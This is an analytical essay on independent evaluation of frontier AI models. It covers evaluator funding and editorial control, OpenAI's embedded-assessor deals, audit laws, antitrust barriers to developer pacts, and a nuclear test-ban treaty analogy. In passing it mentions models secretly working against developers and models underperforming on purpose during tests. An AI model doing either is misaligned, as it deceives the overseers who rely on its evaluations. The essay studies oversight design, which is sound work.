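Most ways to settle a dispute need outsiders whom both sides trust to examine the model. In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give its own evaluators "employee-like access". By the end of autumn, people were arguing about whether the evaluators were independent at all.

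The losing side has more reason to accept a verdict if the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for money. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic said there was no settled way to fund this work yet, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may worry about losing the next contract if it writes an unfavourable report. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors can have opinions about AI too, but they don't lose money when METR criticises a model.

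Accounting had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Several of its many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

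Letting a developer choose its evaluator can do as much harm as letting it pay the evaluator. Suppose a model is over a threshold, and each of five firms has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If a regulator picks one firm at random, the chance of a wrong clearance is 20%. If the developer can consult all five privately and publish only the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8^5).

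There is good experimental evidence from outside AI that auditors report more truthfully when they are independently assigned and paid, and their work is rechecked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random selection among 473 factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditor, paid it from a central fund and repeated some of its measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Repeating a pollution measurement is easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI model, so repeated tests might catch fewer false reports in AI. Assigning evaluators and paying them from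 a common fund would be as easy in AI as it was in Gujarat.

### Who may edit the findings?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

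Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but wasn't seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Its principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delay is reasonable if the finding is a new way around a model's filters, which attackers could use at once, but harder to justify if the finding is that the company misread its own threshold.

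In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had a right to disclose the redactions, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

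His argument has some force, because faster rivals would make the danger worse. But a reader who doubts METR's conclusion can't examine the evidence for it and has to trust METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. A tribunal could also appoint someone independent of both sides to read the redacted passages and rule on whether each needed to stay secret.

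Evaluators may also soften their reports without being ordered to. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but said some of their decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about this.

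### OpenAI's dismissals and the November agreements

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. The company told CNBC that they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was still committed to working with outside assessors.

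Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator something important may also be breaking a confidentiality rule, and outsiders don't know what these three shared. California's AI act protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or some of their colleagues. Private evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who speaks to one takes a greater risk.

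On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their assessors will have access to some internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table combines the terms Transluce published with those quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
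|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and restrictions on using what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; it can't publish results on internal-only models |
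| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of one agreement. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce has editorial control over the rest of its report and can reveal which requests OpenAI refused. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings. This dispute procedure is simple, but its last step is still within OpenAI.

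Critics thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

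Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concluded that the assessments weren't truly independent. That may be too sweeping, since assessors who can publish a list of refused requests have some leverage. For disputes over thresholds, it matters more that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi observes. They may produce useful evidence about OpenAI's models, but nobody has asked them to judge whether the company's next determination is right.

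### Audit laws and the charge of capture

A law can give evaluators rights that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with a bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the act he signed in 2025 has no such requirement. In September 2026 he signed two narrower bills. According to CNBC's outline, one sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

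The policy group Fathom, which proposed these organisations in 2025, wants governments to license them. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight they would come to depend on the big developers for revenue and start approving whatever they reviewed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from one Democrat and one Republican, also provides for such organisations. A register can help a developer or a court find a qualified auditor, but on its own it doesn't oblige anyone to hire one.

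Critics say the companies are writing rules that suit them, and compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem now called regulatory capture. Anthropic backed both Californian bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to support its provision on verification organisations.

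A company's support for a law is weak evidence of capture, because a company might support a good law too. OpenAI had opposed the stricter Californian bill in 2024, so it may have changed its mind about audits or preferred a version with weaker requirements. The relative cost to large and small companies is better evidence. A $5 million audit takes 0.01% of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% from one that earns $100 million. Requiring the same audit of both would protect the larger company from competition, even if legislators didn't intend it to. The revenue threshold in California's 2025 act partly avoids this problem.

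Capture can also happen without lobbying, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and many of the people who understand these models have worked for a developer or may want to. Long waiting periods between developer and evaluator jobs would make evaluators more independent but leave even fewer people to examine each new model.

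## Can a verdict bind rival companies and rival states?

The hypothetical ruling against Halden had force because a regulator could punish the company for ignoring it. If two rival companies promise each other to hold back dangerous models, neither can make the other keep its word. No court can order the United States or China to stop training such a model. Each side also tests its own models in secret and decides for itself what the threshold means.

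In these conditions an honest company can come to look like a cheat. Suppose two rival companies each think there is a 10% chance that the other is cheating. A cheat would clear all its models, while an honest company would clear a borderline model about half the time. When one company clears a borderline model, its rival's suspicion should rise from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. After three in a row it should be about 47%, although an honest company would clear three in a row about one time in eight.

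An evaluator who worked inside two rival companies could tell whether they interpreted a threshold the same way. But Reuters reported that measures under discussion to prevent leaks included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

### Why a pact between developers may be illegal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He accepted that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

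Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow down together could count as a limit on output, in which case safety reasons probably wouldn't make it legal. The firm sees much less risk in companies funding safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

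Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between rival companies. If four developers agree not to release models above a shared threshold, their customers lose better products and all four save the money they would have spent competing. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a similar safety argument from a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

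Courts are more tolerant of safety standards that come from a fair procedure. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later refused to shield the leading steel company from antitrust liability. A panel packed with the biggest developers' staff could also face antitrust liability, while an independent panel with published rules would have a better defence.

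A developer can always stop on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. The legal risk begins when one company's promise depends on another's, because "we will stop if you do" is very close to an agreement. Competitors can legally lobby together for a law, and companies that obey the same federal order aren't conspiring. A threshold that a government sets and enforces therefore avoids most of the legal risk.

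### Do the companies need an exemption?

By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported that some senators had tried to attach an AI exemption to the defence bill.

Antitrust officials were sceptical of the request for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies would protect themselves from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How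 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

Kanter and the companies may be talking about different things. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq considers this a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. So two rivals could probably share their evidence about a disputed model, but they could face a serious legal risk if they agreed to obey the verdict.

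Existing law offers partial protection. Companies that register a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and, if they lose, pay actual damages instead of triple. They can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, but four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). Such a letter also doesn't stop private lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

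The Defense Production Act provides a stronger defence for agreements that the government approves and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Such an agreement would suit a shared AI threshold quite well, since officials would be present at the discussions, but it requires an administration that wants companies to hold models back.

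### The plan to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models without promising to hold any model back. They did this once in 2025, with models that were already public, and published the results. In 2026 they discussed a legally binding version. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese news service relaying a report by The Information, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through an API. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, and neither company would have kept the other's data.

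Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 22 September, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage but was then abandoned for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary, but the original headline, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, fits his version better.

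Ehsan suggests why lawyers might have objected. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A written warning also creates evidence for a later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised the alarm. That liability would help make the tests useful, since a warning that companies can ignore without penalty won't change many decisions. But it also gives each company a reason not to take part unless the law requires everyone to.

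The plan would have done little to settle disputes about thresholds, because the important ones arise before release. Rivals are also better suited to investigating a model than to judging it. Anthropic's staff know how to get the most out of a model and have a strong incentive to look for dangers in OpenAI's, but their company gains if OpenAI has to delay a release.

### A limit of exactly 150 kilotons

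The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over whether one of them had crossed a precisely defined threshold. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but both countries kept testing intensively underground, as a participant in the later talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, they agreed that from 31 March 1976 they would limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

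Nobody disputed what a kiloton was, but the Americans had to infer the size of a Soviet explosion from vibrations that reached instruments thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measured the P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth, and turned their strength into a magnitude, written m_b. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

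log₁₀ Y = 1.25 × m_b − 4.95

For a magnitude of 5.7, the right-hand side is 7.125 − 4.95 = 2.175, so the yield is 10^2.175, or about 150 kilotons.

The hot, geologically active rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The stable rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. To correct for this, you subtract the difference between the sites, called the bias (b):

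log₁₀ Y = 1.25 × (m_b − b) − 4.95

Evernden and Marsh thought the best value for Semipalatinsk was 0.45. If so, a lawful test of 150 kilotons there would register 5.7 + 0.45 = 6.15. An American analyst who saw that magnitude would reach very different conclusions depending on the correction:

| Correction for geology | Estimated yield | How it would look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 kilotons | More than three times the limit |
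| 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977 | 307 kilotons | Twice the limit |
| 0.35, from one scientific method | 200 kilotons | A third over the limit |
| 0.45, from two other methods | 150 kilotons | Lawful |

An error of only 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third.

### Accusations and doubts

In the years after the limit took effect, the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose from 5.8 to 6.2. With the official correction of 0.2, a magnitude of 6.2 corresponds to 355 kilotons. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, and repeated the charge in later reports.

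Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had helped demonstrate the bias in the early 1970s. In Evernden and Marsh's account, the government resisted the finding until 1977 and then chose 0.2 without explanation, although the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. Evernden was defending his own work, but separate methods supported his finding. One used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and weaken by about the same amount in both regions. For the same Soviet tests, uncorrected P-wave estimates of yield were three to four times as high as Rayleigh-wave estimates. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to excuse the Soviets, also found no evidence of cheating.

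Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests came out above the 150-kiloton limit, at 155 to 195 kilotons and averaging about 175. Evernden and Marsh blamed small errors in the formula or differences in the rock, and argued that the Soviets would gain nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. A suspicious official could reply that these were still five breaches. The negotiators had partly foreseen this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation.

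They had also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past explosions, which would have settled much of the argument. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Reagan administration wanted better verification before it would ratify. The lack of data increased the suspicion that was delaying ratification.

### Two explosions and a new protocol

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the American test site in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in September. They lowered a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they could calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without any assumptions about the rock between the test site and a distant instrument. Seismic stations recorded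 the same explosions, so scientists could compare the two methods.

Soviet yield figures also became available for some earlier tests. Ringdal (1989) compared them with recordings made in Norway and found that one type of seismic wave could give very accurate yield estimates. Russia announced more yields in the early 1990s, and *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that they fit a recalculated formula for Semipalatinsk remarkably well.

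In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol. It let each side measure the yield of any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, using a cable at the site or seismic stations inside the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it came into force that December. The Soviets had held their last test in October, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet bomb.

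The episode is good evidence that joint measurement can narrow a factual dispute, even between enemies. But the experiment doesn't deserve all the credit, because the US government had begun to revise its correction by 1986, and relations had improved greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev. The experiment also came too late to measure the disputed tests, but it showed how the ground at Semipalatinsk carried seismic waves, which helped scientists reinterpret the old records.

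The treaty gives much less guidance on vague thresholds because, although "slight" was a vague word, the main argument was about kilotons. Likewise, the joint test in the Halden case showed how many networks the model could break into, but not whether that number counted as "many".

### What can outsiders see of an AI model?

A large nuclear explosion sends a signal around the world even if the country responsible withholds its data, but an AI model gives off nothing similar. Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, observes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. He criticises Amodei for modelling a proposed speed limit for self-improving AI on the SALT agreements, which capped missiles that satellites could count.

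Outsiders can see some signs of a data centre's computing capacity, such as its cooling equipment, its power supply and its owner's chip purchases. Suppose an observer estimates from these that a site could have performed 2 × 10^26 operations in three months. If only a tenth of them went into training, the true figure is 2 × 10^25. If all of them did, and the developer's methods are three times as efficient as the observer's own, the training was equivalent to 6 × 10^26 operations using the observer's methods. The highest estimate is 30 times the lowest, a far bigger gap than the one caused by ignoring geology at Semipalatinsk. The observer also still doesn't know what the model can do.

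Training efficiency matters in an AI dispute the way geology did in the nuclear one. But training methods change from year to year, unlike the rock under Kazakhstan, so a joint experiment on AI would soon be out of date and the two sides would have to repeat it.

An AI test would also be harder to run than the nuclear experiment. The visitors would need to know that the model in the test room was the one the developer actually used, and that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. In the nuclear experiment, devices limited what the cable could record, so that it showed the yield but not the bomb's design. An AI test is harder to limit, because the visitors may learn a new attack by watching a model solve a hacking task. A shared measure such as perplexity would give both sides the same unit, but each would still have to trust the other's reading.

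### The dialogue between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's version, published the next day, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House had said both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is harmless so far, but an official may one day have to decide whether a rogue program counts as an "SI incident" that should be reported to Beijing.

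On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, though he did not expect their interests always to coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Chinese summary of the leaders' own meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

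The most specific result came on 20 November, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that a computer has chosen. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session in November, and the two governments have not announced a shared capability threshold or anyone to judge whether a model has crossed it.

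Their planned exchange of testing methods could still lead to something like the 1988 experiment. Both governments could begin by testing the same freely downloadable model, so that neither would risk exposing secrets from its own best systems. If the model broke into three networks in one side's tests and nine in the other's, the testers could look for the cause, as Halden and Northlight did with their time limits, before either government had to accuse the other of anything.
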